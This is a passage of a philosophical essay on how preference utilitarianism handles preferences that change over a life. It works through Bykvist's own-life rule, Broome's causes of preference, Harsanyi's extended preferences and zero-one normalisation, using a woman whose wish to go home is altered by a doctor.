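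Appealing to idealised preferences does not settle the woman's case. The treatment did not improve her reasoning, so this appeal gives us no reason to discount u_old. But if she reasons just as well afterwards and knows just as much, it gives us no reason to discount u_new either.

### Informed people who still disagree

*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* presents a dilemma for anyone who hopes that ideal preferences will stay fixed. If we idealise a person only by giving her all the relevant facts and correcting her reasoning, what she wants will still depend on the personality and character she starts with. Bykvist's philosopher in Oxford and the fiddler she might have become in Sweden could know the same facts, reason equally well, and still each prefer her own life. Bykvist makes the same objection to Harsanyi's account of rational preferences in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across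 Time* (2022).

Some theorists ask what a fully informed version of a person would want for her as she is, with her limited knowledge and existing tastes. This avoids treating an ordinary person as if she had the tastes of someone who knew everything. Such an adviser might well recommend that the woman move home if she had not had the treatment, and stay if she had. But her family is deciding whether she should have the treatment, and advisers modelled on her before and after it could disagree about that, even if both knew everything relevant.

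Requiring less information does not solve the problem of changing preferences. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) rejects theories that require complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, and defends theories that require only accurate information and reasonable consistency. These are easier to apply to real people, and they avoid the complaint that a fully informed person would be too different from us to judge what is good for us. But because they correct people's preferences less, they leave more room for earlier and later selves to disagree. Fumagalli answers five objections to his view, but none concerns changing preferences.

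### Desires conditional on their own persistence

Information can resolve the disagreement when someone wants something only if she will still want it later. In *Desire and Satisfaction*, Shaw (2019) discusses desires that Parfit called "implicitly conditional on their own persistence". For example, a man who plans to have ice cream after dinner usually wants it only if he will still feel like it then. If he has lost his appetite by then, going without does not frustrate his earlier desire, because that desire no longer applies, just as a bet no longer applies when the match is cancelled.

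In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist applies this idea to the man who will wish he were single if he marries. If his wish to marry is conditional, he may lose it once he knows this. But if he thinks marriage is sacred, he may still want to marry, because he thinks it has value whether or not he would favour it. Bykvist says personal ideals are characteristically unconditional in this way.

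If the woman had wanted to live at home only for as long as she kept wanting to, she would not have given life B a score of 1. Knowing that the treatment would make her just as happy to stay, she might not have minded which life she led, and the £200 treatment would have been a reasonable choice. But her wish to go home is unconditional, so telling her about her later preferences does not change her mind.

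The distinction also matters for wishes that people have lost. Preference utilitarians can ignore those that were conditional on the person still having them, but unconditional ones, like Parfit's wish to be a poet, are harder to dismiss. H. E. Baber thinks that fulfilling them can add to a person's well-being even after she has lost them. The University of Oxford talk *Past Desires and Well-being* argues that desire theorists have to reject this view. If so, once the treatment has removed the woman's wish to live at home, fulfilling it would not add to her well-being, even though the wish was unconditional.

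### A single true utility function

We could ensure that a person's ideal preferences are the same for all her possible selves by defining them as the preferences she would have if she knew everything about what is valuable and cared only about that. But Bykvist objects that this makes the preferences an "idle wheel", because what is good for her is then whatever is objectively valuable in her life, and her ideal preferences match it by definition. They could not even break a tie between two equally valuable lives, because her ideal self would be indifferent between them.

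Pettigrew examines a theory of this kind, similar to one the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood defends. It holds that there is one correct utility function, and that what a person values at any time reflects her opinions about it. Effie, who is 20, is deciding whether to join the army. She thinks the true value of being a soldier is equally likely to be 9 or 1, and that civilian life is worth 5 either way. She therefore values being a soldier at 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5, the same as civilian life. By the age of 30 she will be 90 per cent confident of one figure or the other, but she can't yet tell which. She will then value being a soldier at either 8.2 or 1.8. These possibilities are equally likely and average 5, so her present valuation already takes both into account.

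People can sometimes predict how their opinions will change. Franklin now prefers giving to health charities, but he knows he will prefer educational ones by the time he retires, and he considers both views reasonable. According to the theory, he should treat his later opinion as possible evidence about what is valuable, revise his present opinion if the evidence warrants it, and act on the result. Pettigrew explains that this would not be unfair to his later self, because both selves are trying to find out the same truth, like two forecasters who disagree about the weather.

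If the theory were true, it would deal with every case of changing values. Pettigrew rejects it because it requires too many objective facts. Most people agree that destroying the world is worse than scratching a finger. But the theory also needs a fact about whether playing in a band is better than studying physics, and by exactly how much.

The theory would let the woman's family disregard her later wish to stay. Pettigrew mentions someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms and knows that in ten minutes he will be confident that he is floating in outer space. His future confidence gives him no reason to believe it now. If preferences are opinions about value, the woman's family can likewise disregard a preference produced by the doctor. But this treats the preference as unreliable evidence about which life is better, whereas a preference utilitarian thinks that preferences are what make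 one life better than another.

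## Judging each life by the preferences held in it

The woman would have different preferences in her two lives, and the standards considered so far mostly use one set to judge both. Under the own-life rule, we instead judge life A by u_old and life B by u_new, and then compare the results. Krister Bykvist defends this rule in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, where he also shows that two natural ideas about preferences and welfare contradict each other if preferences can change.

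### Bykvist's grid

Bykvist arranges a person's attitudes in a grid. Each row gives the attitudes she would have while leading one possible life, and each column gives all the ratings of one life. The woman's table is such a grid, with the attitudes she has if she leads life A in the upper row and those she has if she leads life B in the lower row.

Unlike an ordinary utility function, the grid has a meaningful zero. A positive number means she favours a life, in that she is drawn to it, is glad to think of it, or sees it in a good light. A negative number means she disfavours it, and zero means she is indifferent. Bykvist needs the zero because people can prefer one thing to another without favouring either. He would rather not have a headache than have one, but he feels neutral about not having one. If satisfying every such preference did him good, we could improve his life by giving him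 more wishes to be free of headaches he doesn't have.

To keep the grid simple, Bykvist assumes that all the lives are equally long, that each number represents an attitude to a whole life, and that the person holds this attitude with the same strength throughout. He also leaves out any preferences that a theory would disqualify, such as irrational or non-autonomous ones.

### Two principles in conflict

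Bykvist calls the two natural ideas World-Bound Well-Being and Dominance. According to World-Bound Well-Being, a life is good for someone if and only if she would favour it while leading it. According to Dominance, one life is better for her than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she led.

Suppose Megan could become a lawyer or a gardener. As a lawyer, she would be indifferent to her life and dislike the thought of gardening. As a gardener, she would like her life but think she would have liked being a lawyer even more.

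| | Lawyer's life | Gardener's life |
|---|---|---|
| Megan's attitudes as a lawyer | 0 | −2 |
| Megan's attitudes as a gardener | 8 | 6 |

The contradiction follows in a few steps:

1. As a lawyer, Megan would not favour her life. By World-Bound Well-Being, the lawyer's life is not good for her.
2. As a gardener, she would favour her life, so the gardener's life is good for her.
3. A life that is not good for her cannot be better for her than one that is. The lawyer's life is therefore not better for her.
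4. But she would prefer the lawyer's life whichever life she led (0 to −2, and 8 to 6). By Dominance, the lawyer's life is better for her.

The argument uses only the order of the numbers within each row and whether they are above zero, so we can't escape it by denying that the 8 and the −2 are on the same scale. Giving Megan more information would help only if it happened to make her attitudes in the two lives agree, and appealing to her actual preferences would make the answer depend on which life she chose. The conflict also affects some theories that give preferences a smaller role. For example, someone might hold that a life is good for a person only if it is objectively worthwhile and she endorses it, and use her preferences to choose between equally worthwhile lives. If law and gardening are equally worthwhile, this theorist faces the same contradiction.

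### Why Dominance has to go

Many economists would keep Dominance and stop asking whether a life is good, since they think only comparisons between lives make sense. But Dominance can produce a circle. Suppose a man could be a potter, a sailor or a teacher, and would have these attitudes:

| | Potter's life | Sailor's life | Teacher's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes as a potter | 2 | 1 | 3 |
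| Attitudes as a sailor | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Attitudes as a teacher | 1 | 3 | 2 |

He would prefer the potter's life to the sailor's both as a potter and as a sailor, so by Dominance the potter's life is better for him. In the same way, the sailor's life is better than the teacher's, and the teacher's is better than the potter's. This ranking is circular, even though his preferences within each row are consistent. Philosophers disagree about whether "better than" could be circular. Even if it could, the ranking wouldn't help the man choose, because whichever life he chose, another would be better. Utilitarians couldn't use it either, because they need numbers to add up, and no three numbers can represent such a ranking.

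Bykvist also argues that comparisons leave out something important. Suppose that in one life a man would hate both of the lives open to him, and in the other he would love both:

| | Life 1 | Life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes in life 1 | −20 | −20 |
| Attitudes in life 2 | 20 | 20 |

He would detest life 1 while leading it and love life 2 while leading it, so it is very hard to believe that he would be equally well off in both. Yet someone who looked only at his preferences between the two lives would have to call them equally good, because he would never prefer either to the other.

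Dennis McKerlie discusses a similar example in *Comments on Krister Bykvist ‘Prudence for Changing Selves’* (2007). A man will hate his life if he marries and love it if he stays single, but either way he would prefer to be married. Bykvist thinks it obvious that he should stay single. McKerlie suggests that Bykvist may be assuming that preferences between lives count for nothing when weighed against how much a person wants the life he has. McKerlie accepts the broad form of Bykvist's solution, which is that when a choice will create one of two future selves, prudence requires us to create the one who will be better off. This leaves open what makes a self better off.

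### Adding up the columns

We could give each life a single score by adding up its column, rather than relying on comparisons. The score would then reflect the attitudes of every possible version of the person. But if we included every attitude she could conceivably have, they would cancel out, so we would have to include only those she would have in lives that are really open to her.

Even adding up a life's ratings under each set of preferences the person might have gives strange results. Suppose that whether a man lived in Leeds or in York, he would rate life in Leeds at 0 and life in York at 20. York is clearly better for him. Now suppose he could also move to Hull, where he would come to rate Leeds at 50 and York at 5. The ratings for Leeds now add up to 50 and those for York to 45, so Leeds comes out better. But if he is choosing between Leeds and York, it's hard to see why it should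 matter what he would think of them in Hull.

The columns also fail in the case of the man who would hate life 1 and love life 2. Both columns add up to zero, because his hatred of life 2 while leading life 1 cancels his love of life 2 while leading it. If he led life 2, he would love it and have no regrets, and the attitudes he would have had in another life would make no difference to him.

### Regret and the rows

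We could instead add up the rows, so that someone's well-being depends on all the attitudes she has in the life she leads. The most plausible reason to do this is regret. Someone who likes her life but badly wishes she had led another seems worse off than someone who likes her life just as much and has no such wish.

Bykvist considers a simple version of this idea, which takes a person's rating of her own life and subtracts the gap between that rating and her rating of the life she would most like to have led. In York, the man rates his life at 20. If he would also rate a life of perfect bliss on an island at 100, his score is 20 − 80 = −60. In Leeds, he is indifferent to his own life, rates life in York at 20 and doesn't care about the island, so his score is 0 − 20 = −20. He therefore counts as worse off in the city he loves than in the one he is indifferent to, because in York he would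 prefer an island life that may not be available to him.

We could reduce this effect by giving regret less weight, but Bykvist has a better objection. McKerlie defended counting regret by describing a man who is satisfied with his career but deeply regrets never writing a book expressing his best ideas. Bykvist agrees that the regret matters to this man's well-being. However, the numbers in the grid represent attitudes to whole lives, and the man's life includes both the career and the regret. How much he favours that life already depends on the regret, so subtracting it would count it twice.

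Bykvist doubts that an unsatisfied preference is bad if the person feels no regret. Suppose a woman leads the life she ranks highest out of a hundred. She also prefers her second choice to her third, and this preference is unsatisfied because she isn't leading her second choice. It would be odd to say that this makes her worse off, when she already has the life she most wants. We could instead count only preferences for lives that a person ranks above their own. Someone who misses such a life goes without something good, but "the absence of a good does not make a bad," and Bykvist doesn't see how missing it makes their life worse if it causes them no unwanted feelings.

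### The diagonal

Bykvist therefore uses only the numbers on the diagonal of the grid, from top left to bottom right, which show how much the person would favour each life while leading it. One life is better for her than another if she would favour the first while leading it more than she would favour the second while leading that one. If she would favour one life while leading it, but would be indifferent to the other or dislike it while leading that one, we can rank them without comparing the strengths of two favourable attitudes.

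The diagonal avoids the problems Bykvist found with the other methods. The man who would hate life 1 and love life 2 scores −20 in one and 20 in the other, so life 2 is better. The potter, the sailor and the teacher would each rate their own life at 2, so if those numbers are on one scale, the three lives are equally good and there is no circle. Adding a third life to the grid doesn't change the comparison between the original two. The answer is also the same whichever life the person goes on to lead.

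For Megan, the gardener's life is better, by 6 to 0. She would disagree with this ranking in both lives, since she would always prefer the law. Bykvist accepts that a life can be better for someone even if she would not rank it higher while leading it. This is quite plausible for Megan, because as a lawyer she would get nothing from her life that she cares about. But suppose her attitudes were these instead:

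| | Lawyer's life | Gardener's life |
|---|---|---|
| Megan's attitudes as a lawyer | 5 | 2 |
| Megan's attitudes as a gardener | 20 | 10 |

Megan would now like both lives whichever one she led, and would still always prefer the law. The diagonal again favours gardening, by 10 to 5. Perhaps gardening would make her more enthusiastic about everything, including the legal career she didn't have. Even if it is better to love one's life than to hate it, this extra enthusiasm may not justify overriding a preference she would have in either life. A defender of the rule can reply that people who are enthusiastic about the life they lead are better off, which is often true. But on that view, anyone who can make people more enthusiastic can make their lives better without changing anything else.

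### The return of the reward

If the numbers are on the same scale, the own-life rule ranks life B higher for the woman, by 9 to 6, so it again gives a preference utilitarian who uses it a reason to choose the treatment.

Some changes that increase the plain sum don't count as improvements under this rule. Because the grid records only attitudes to whole lives, the cravings of Parfit's addict don't count separately. If he favours his life with the drug less than he would have favoured a life without it, taking the drug makes him worse off.

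However, a treatment that makes someone favour her whole life gets full credit. Under the own-life rule, unlike the fixed-standard rule, life B counts as better the more strongly the doctor makes the woman want to stay. Zinke's preference adjustment machine would score equally well under the own-life rule if it made each person love the life they already had.

Bykvist could object that the doctor forced u_new on the woman, and that the grid includes only autonomous attitudes. But if we remove u_new, the own-life rule can't score life B. It can't use u_old, because it doesn't allow one life to be judged by attitudes held in another, and Bykvist sets aside lives towards which the person has no attitudes. The objection also wouldn't apply if the woman had freely asked for the treatment. Bykvist acknowledges that his solution doesn't deal with the creation and satisfaction of new preferences,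 and says it is only one part of a complete theory of well-being.

### Whether anyone may bring about the better life

Even if life B is better for the woman, it does not follow that a doctor may treat her against her will, because people often have no right to impose a benefit on someone.

Howard retells a story about an old clown from the Fratellini family, who said on television that his father had broken his legs when he was a child to make him walk comically. The clown was grateful. Howard thinks the father was obviously not justified, even if he could have predicted this gratitude. In her view, he considered only the attitudes his son would have in one future, when he should have considered all the relevant ones. She thinks parents deciding whether to give a deaf baby cochlear implants should make the same wider comparison, since the child may come to value either being deaf or being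 able to hear.

The own-life rule does compare all the futures, but this doesn't always protect the child. Suppose the son rates his life as a clown at 9, and would have rated his life at 8 if he had become a baker with sound legs. The clown's life is then better for him by the own-life rule, but most people would still say his father had no right to break his legs.

Preference utilitarianism, as a view about which outcome is best, is compatible with a separate rule against altering people without their consent. But many utilitarians also believe that we should always bring about the best outcome, so they can't add such a rule. Those who reject that belief can add the rule, but they have to justify it by something other than the amount of satisfaction it produces, and Zinke doubted that a preference utilitarian could do this.

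A rule about consent also doesn't help someone choosing for herself. Bykvist proposed the own-life standard in *Prudence for Changing Selves* as an account of what a person ought to do for her own good. By that standard, if the doctor offered the woman a free choice between the move and the treatment, she would be imprudent to choose the move. Before the treatment she would find this advice very strange, since she most wants to avoid staying away. She might reasonably refuse, and say that her own good isn't the only thing she cares about.

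A similar change can happen without a doctor. Many emigrants long for home at first and gradually come to love the place where they live. Their families are usually pleased for them, and few people would say that their lives had got worse. This suggests that some of our resistance to the treatment concerns what the doctor does rather than how well the woman's life goes afterwards. But the comparison is imperfect, because emigrants usually come to love a place through the friends they make and the things they do there, whereas the treatment would work just as well if there were nothing to love.

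### Preferences that change within one life

Life B also raises a problem that Bykvist's grid was designed to avoid. The grid assumes that people keep the same attitudes throughout a life, but in life B the woman holds u_old before the treatment, when she still wants to go home, and u_new after it. The score of 9 ignores u_old, which gives life B only 1.

McKerlie (2007), in *Rational Choice, Changes in Values over Time, and Well-Being*, describes three common views about choices that affect times when we will have different values. We could take both sets of values into account, rely on our present values, or judge each time by the values we will hold then. In *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, Bykvist takes something like the last view about how well off people are at particular times. He borrows an example from Thomas Nagel, in which a person loves his adventurous life when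 young and prefers his quiet life when old. If he rates his youth at 4 while young and his old age at 2 while old, he was better off when he was young. We can make this comparison even if, when young, he never thought about old age and, when old, he can't remember his youth.

Bykvist still thinks that attitudes to other times matter. A child who grows up in hardship may long for a fulfilling adult life and later get it. He thinks this makes her life as a whole better, although it doesn't make her childhood any less bad. Similarly, a writer who falls into a coma just after finishing his great work benefits from its publication, although not at any particular time. If this is right, the woman's earlier wish to spend her later years at home counts against life B as a whole, even though she is content in those years. Bykvist leaves open how much such wishes count, but suggests that it may depend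 on how long a person had the wish, how it arose, and how closely she is connected psychologically to the self who had it.

Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, argues that people's attitudes to other times also affect how well off they are when they hold those attitudes. She thinks Bykvist's view seems right only because we misunderstand the examples. A young man who likes grapes may know that he will dislike them when he is old. He probably doesn't care whether he has grapes then; he likes having them now. In cases like this his two selves don't really disagree, and it makes sense to judge each time by the tastes he has then. But if he does care now about what happens in his old age, Moreno sees no reason to ignore this in judging how well off he is now.

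The woman really cares about her later years, so Moreno's argument applies to her. The argument is a weaker objection to Bykvist's original rule for comparing possible lives. A person's youth and old age both happen, so events in one can satisfy or frustrate a wish she has in the other. But if the woman leads life B, life A never happens, and she never has the feelings she would have had in it.

### Fleeting and long-standing desires

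Desires can also become stronger or weaker without disappearing. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, criticises a theory he calls simple concurrentism, on which the benefit of satisfying a desire depends on how strong the desire is at that moment. An angry driver's desire to shout at another motorist may be stronger than his desire to finish the book he is writing has ever been. On this theory, shouting does him more good than finishing the book. If his desire to finish the book weakens just before he writes the last page, finishing it also benefits him much less than it would have a moment earlier.

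The theory must also account for desires that change in strength while they are being satisfied, as when someone's desire to ride a rollercoaster weakens on the steepest part. Chris Heathwood suggests treating each brief interval as a separate satisfied desire. Mariqueo-Russell replies that if the intervals last one second, someone who wants to play a ninety-minute football match gets 5,400 satisfied desires, while someone who wants to reach the summit of Everest gets one. The climber's desire would have to be thousands of times stronger to count as much.

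Mariqueo-Russell proposes that the benefit of satisfying a desire should depend on the desire's average strength over the time a person has it, and should be greater the longer she has had it. We could multiply strength by time but let each extra year add less than the one before, so that weak desires don't become very important just because they are old. On this view, finishing the book can easily matter more than shouting.

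This would reduce the reward for treating the woman. Her wish to go home may be twenty years old, while her wish to stay is new, so satisfying the new wish would at first do her less good than its strength suggests. But the older wish's advantage would shrink the longer she kept the new one, and could disappear if extra years eventually added nothing. A doctor could also make up for the new wish's short history by making it stronger.

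Mariqueo-Russell discusses two difficulties for his proposal. One is that people could apparently benefit by putting off what they want, since their desires would then last longer. He accepts this for some ambitions, such as climbing Everest before one dies, but points out that a thirsty person who waits to drink suffers frustration in the meantime. The other involves two desires that last equally long and have the same average strength, but one triples in strength by the time it is satisfied, while the other falls to a third of its original strength. On his theory, they are equally important, although many people would think it better to satisfy the one that has grown. He suggests people think this because satisfying it usually feels better, and desire theorists don't think feelings are what ultimately matter.

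That reply seems incomplete. We might favour the growing desire because the person now cares more about its object, regardless of how she will feel when she gets it. Brandt had a similar reason for finding it strange to act on what one wanted ten years ago. But giving more weight to what people care about now also means giving more weight to whatever the doctor has most recently made the woman want.

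## Putting utilities before and after the change on one scale

The own-life rule ranks the woman's life B above her life A because 9 is more than 6. But the 9 comes from u_new and the 6 from u_old, and each function represents only the preferences she has at one time. If we divide both u_new scores by 3, they still represent the same preferences, including her preferences among gambles.

| | Life A: home, preferences unchanged | Life B: away, preferences altered |
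|---|---|---|
| u_old | 6 | 1 |
| u_new | 2 | 9 |
| u_new divided by 3 | 2/3 | 3 |

Life A now wins by 6 to 3, although neither the woman's preferences nor anything else about the two lives has changed.

More generally, we can replace u_new with a × u_new + b, for any positive a and any b. Life B beats life A only if 9a + b is more than 6, and the woman's preferences do not determine a or b. Bykvist's grid has a meaningful zero, so we cannot add a constant and b must be 0, but life B then wins only if a is more than 2/3. To use the own-life rule here, we need a common scale, so we have to find both a, which sets the unit, and b, which sets the zero.

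### Causes and objects of preference

One might hope to avoid the problem by writing a single function that includes whatever changes a person's tastes. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, shows why this doesn't work. Suppose people care more about comfort and less about excitement as they age. If c is the amount of comfort in someone's life, e the amount of excitement and t her age, her utility function might be

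U = (t/100) × log c + (1 − t/100) × log e.

Say her life is comfortable but rather dull, with log c = 3 and log e = 1. Then U is 1.8 when she is 40 and 2.6 when she is 80, so getting older seems to have been good for her. But at any given age t/100 is just a positive number, and dividing by it gives a second function that represents the same preferences between comfort and excitement:

V = log c + (100/t − 1) × log e.

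By this function, her utility falls from 4.5 at 40 to 3.25 at 80. Neither function shows whether she likes getting older. She ranks comfort and excitement, so they are the objects of her preferences, while her age is only a cause of those preferences. Broome writes the function as U(c, e; t) to separate objects from causes, and warns against reading the semicolon as a comma.

The mistake is easier to make with addiction. The economist Menahem Yaari proposed in 1978 that one history of consumption is better for a person than another if it raises her utility at some time and lowers it at none. Suppose someone drinks an amount w1 of whisky, and later has w2 of whisky and b2 of bread. The more she drank earlier, the more bread she will later give up for a drink. We can represent her later tastes by w1 × w2 + b2, or equally well by w2 + b2/w1, which is the first function divided by w1. If she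 later has 2 units of whisky and 6 of bread, the functions give these scores:

| Earlier whisky (w1) | w1 × w2 + b2 | w2 + b2/w1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 4 |

Both functions imply that after 3 units of earlier whisky, she would swap three units of bread for one more of whisky. But by the first, the heavier drinking raised her later utility from 8 to 12, and by the second it halved it. Yaari's condition would therefore count the drinking in her favour or against her depending on which function we happened to write down. At the later time, she may not care at all how much she used to drink. (Yaari avoided the mistake in a later paper.)

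Sometimes what shapes a person's preferences is also something she has preferences about, as in the woman's case, where the life she leads affects how she ranks lives. In a similar example from Broome, comfort is addictive, and t in the first pair of formulas now stands for the amount of comfort a person is used to. Option X offers 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, and option Y offers 40 of comfort and 60 of excitement. She prefers whichever option she is living with. If we score each option by the preferences she would have while living with it, the formula for U gives a tie, at about 1.71 each, but the formula for V gives 2.85 for X and 4.27 for Y. This is the own-life rule, and its answer depends on which formula we use, even though both represent the same preferences. Broome concludes that there is no good reason to think either formula measures how well off she is.

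Asking about gambles would not help, because in each example the second function is the first divided by a positive number, which leaves preferences among gambles unchanged. So a person's preferences at each time, even together with a full account of what caused them, do not determine a common scale.

Utilities before and after the change might still share a scale if they measure something more than preferences. Pettigrew thinks they measure the strength of desires, which he takes to be a real psychological quantity that we know by its effects. The more strongly someone wants a thing, the more she hopes for it, the more disappointed she is to miss it, and the more she will risk to get it. Asking about gambles is a way of measuring this quantity, and like a thermometer, it can give a wrong reading. If he is right, there is a fact about whether the treated woman wants to stay more than she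 once wanted to go home, and we need a way to find it out.

### Harsanyi's extended preferences

Harsanyi hoped to get a common scale from preferences alone. Voorhoeve used extended preferences to judge Paul's life as an artist and as a banker, but Harsanyi wanted to compare different people. Pettigrew explains the method with Aneri, who knows her friends Ben and Camille well. Aneri ranks possibilities such as being Ben with one job and being Camille with another, imagining each friend's tastes and circumstances. Her preferences among gambles then give each possibility a score, as they did for the holidays in Cardiff and Bangkok. All the scores come from one person's preferences, so they are on one scale. The method also requires Aneri to rank Ben's possible lives as Ben does, and Camille's as Camille does.

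We could regard the woman before and after her treatment as two such friends, and ask someone to rank living at home with the old preferences against staying away with the new ones. But it is hard to choose whom to ask, because the woman gives one answer before the treatment and the opposite after it.

Harsanyi thought that everyone would rank options the same way if we described them fully enough. If one person prefers an adventurous life and another a quiet one, something in their genes or histories made them differ. In principle, psychologists could find a law, the same for everyone, that predicts a person's preferences from a complete list of such causes. Suppose we add the causes to the options, so that one option is a life of adventure together with a taste for adventure and the upbringing that produced it. Harsanyi thought nothing would then be left to make people's rankings differ.

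Broome accepts that such a law would be the same for everyone, but points out that it would still predict different rankings for people with different histories. The causes are part of the options someone contemplates, but they have also shaped the person contemplating them. Including an upbringing in an option doesn't free her from the effects of her own. Broome prefers being an academic with an academic's values to being a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, because an academic has some chance of adding to knowledge. He expects that a financial adviser would prefer the reverse. Knowing that the other's life comes with different values doesn't change either person's mind. Similarly, the woman gives life B only 1 even with the treatment and its effects included.

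Harsanyi's work contains a second argument. If I had every one of Ben's characteristics, nothing of my own personality would remain, so his life would be exactly as good for me as for Ben. The same is true of anyone else who imagines being him. If people prefer what would be better for them, they should therefore all rank such lives in the same order. Broome accepts all of this except the claim that people prefer what would be better for them. One defence is that a life is better for someone because she prefers it, but whether Ben is better off than Camille can hardly depend on my preference. The other defence is that informed, rational people tend to prefer what is better for them. This assumes that well-being doesn't consist in satisfied preferences, so a preference utilitarian can't use it. Broome also doubts this defence, because he thinks informed people can reasonably weigh knowledge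 against wealth in different ways.

Broome is sure that we can compare how well off different people are, and concludes that the comparisons must rest on something other than preferences. This is a serious conclusion for a preference utilitarian, who needs such comparisons even when nobody's preferences change.

### Sympathetic judges

Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, keeps extended preferences but replaces empathy with sympathy. One of his objections to Harsanyi is that people may not be able to coherently imagine being someone else. For example, Sue Dean, born in 1980, has to compare being Cleopatra with being Shakespeare, but if the time of a person's birth is essential to who she is, Sue could not have been born in ancient Egypt. Greaves and Lederman think such preferences make sense anyway, just as a deluded man can believe he is the philosopher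 David Hume without believing that two different people are identical. The difficulty is even smaller for the woman, because she really could lead either life.

Adler's other objection is that people can prefer a life for reasons unrelated to how good it is for the person living it. Someone who believes strongly in punishment might prefer the life of a wrongdoer who goes to prison to that of one who escapes, although prison is worse for the wrongdoer. He therefore asks what a spectator would want for someone if she cared wholeheartedly about that person and nobody else. Her answer can compare two possible lives of the same person. To compare the lives of two different people, she has to judge directly who is better off, because she can't care exclusively about each of them at once. Under the rule Adler discusses for combining different spectators' judgments, one life is at least as good as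 another only if every spectator judges it to be.

In the woman's case, the spectators would presumably include people with her old values and people with her new ones. If they disagreed about how to rank her two lives, the rule would make the lives incomparable. Adler recognises that the rule may leave too many lives unranked. Greaves and Lederman also point out that a spectator's judgement about who is better off is a belief, not a preference, so anyone who relies on it no longer bases comparisons on preferences alone.

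Adler thinks sympathy can also help us compare the sizes of differences in well-being. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, argues that Adler's account gives us only a ranking. A ranking would be enough to choose between the woman's two lives if they affected nobody else. But if her brother would gain from her coming home, a utilitarian needs to know how much she would gain or lose to weigh it against his gain.

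### When extended preferences conflict

Greaves and Lederman accept that people have extended preferences, but argue that a preference theory can't use those preferences to compare people. In their example, Olga values an academic's life and Neil values a banker's. Each would prefer their own kind of life even when the description includes the other's tastes. Olga might even think so little of a banker's tastes that she would want them to go unsatisfied if she had them.

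Disagreements like this can make a ranking circular. Suppose Olga and Neil face two situations, and each prefers the first for themselves. Suppose also that everyone, including the two of them, would rather be Olga in the second situation than Neil in the first, and would rather be Neil in the second than Olga in the first. If we respect all these preferences, we get four comparisons:

1. Olga in the first situation is better off than Olga in the second.
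2. Olga in the second is better off than Neil in the first.
3. Neil in the first is better off than Neil in the second.
4. Neil in the second is better off than Olga in the first.

The last comparison takes us back to where we started. We could prevent this by requiring informed and rational people to accept each person's own ranking of her own lives. But Olga seems to be both informed and rational. If we justified the requirement by saying that rational people never go against the facts about who is better off, then any disagreement between rational people about two lives would make those lives incomparable. In any sizable country, someone would nearly always disagree.

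We could avoid this too by requiring rational people to agree about everything. Then a person's ideal preferences would depend on everyone else's, and the theory would explain very little. One life would be better than another because rational people prefer it, but people would count as rational only if they preferred the better life.

Combining different extended preferences into one ranking is difficult for another reason. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, and Greaves and Lederman (2017), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, present a related problem for extended preferences. They recommend giving up the condition that the ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two.

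If extended preferences did allow us to compare people, they would also help with changes of preference. Greaves and Lederman suggest dividing a changing person into "preference-slices", each lasting as long as her preferences stay the same, and comparing the slices as if they were different people. But the woman's two slices disagree, as Olga and Neil do. Greaves and Lederman recommend that preference theorists look elsewhere. Theorists could work out comparisons from the structure of each person's own ranking, or accept as a basic fact that some desires are stronger than others, even when different people have them.

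### The zero-one rule

The zero-one rule uses only the structure of each ranking. It assigns 0 to the outcome a person ranks lowest and 1 to the one she ranks highest, and spaces the rest in proportion. Suppose lives A and B are the only outcomes, and we apply the rule to the woman before and after the treatment. Then u_old is 1 for life A and 0 for life B, and u_new is the reverse. Under the own-life rule, each life scores 1, so they tie.

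This requires no empathy or memory, and it removes one of the doctor's advantages. If he made her wish to stay a hundred times stronger, life B would still score 1. But the treatment is much cheaper than the move, so a utilitarian who thought the lives equally good would choose the treatment. Zinke's preference adjustment machine could still give everyone a perfect score.

The result also depends on which other outcomes we include. Suppose we add a third life, in which the woman is at home and rich. Before the treatment she would score it at 11, and afterwards at 5. Her old scores now run from 1 to 11, so life A gets (6 − 1)/(11 − 1) = 0.5. Her new scores still run from 2 to 9, so life B gets 1 and ranks higher. But nobody has offered her the third life, and adding it doesn't change her attitudes to the other two.

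Pettigrew makes this objection with two imaginary people. Michael keeps thinking of worse things that could happen. Suppose that his best outcome is worth 10, his worst is worth −10, and a lemon ice cream is worth 2. The zero-one rule gives the ice cream a utility of 12/20 = 0.6. If he then imagines a horror worth −90, the ice cream's utility rises to 92/100 = 0.92. Kimmy keeps thinking of better things. If she starts with the same numbers and imagines a delight worth 90, her ice cream falls from 0.6 to 0.12. But surely neither has changed how much they value ice cream. People who have been through a disaster may rate an ordinary day more highly than they used to, but Pettigrew points out that this could be a change in how they report their well-being.

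We could answer the objection about Michael and Kimmy by using one fixed list of outcomes for everyone, so that imagining new ones made no difference. But the rule would still treat mild and passionate preferences alike. If the treatment left the woman with only a very slight preference for staying, life B would still get 1.

The philosopher Richard Bradley, whose proposal Gandjour discusses, sets zero at something a person is indifferent to rather than at her worst outcome. Anything she likes less gets a negative number, so Michael's nightmares no longer raise the value of his ice cream. But this fixes only the zero, so we could still divide the woman's new scores by 3, which was enough to reverse the ranking of her two lives. Gandjour objects that utilitarians need to know how far satisfying one person's preference can make up for frustrating another's, and they can't work this out from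 a shared zero alone.

### Fixed points

We can mark a scale on a blank thermometer by putting it in ice water and then in boiling water. We could similarly match u_new to u_old by finding two outcomes that the woman values exactly as much after the treatment as before, as long as she doesn't value the two equally. Suppose that u_old gives these outcomes 2 and 4, and u_new gives them 3 and 9. Then 3a + b = 2 and 9a + b = 4, so a = 1/3 and b = 1. Life B gets 9/3 + 1 = 4, which is less than life A's 6.

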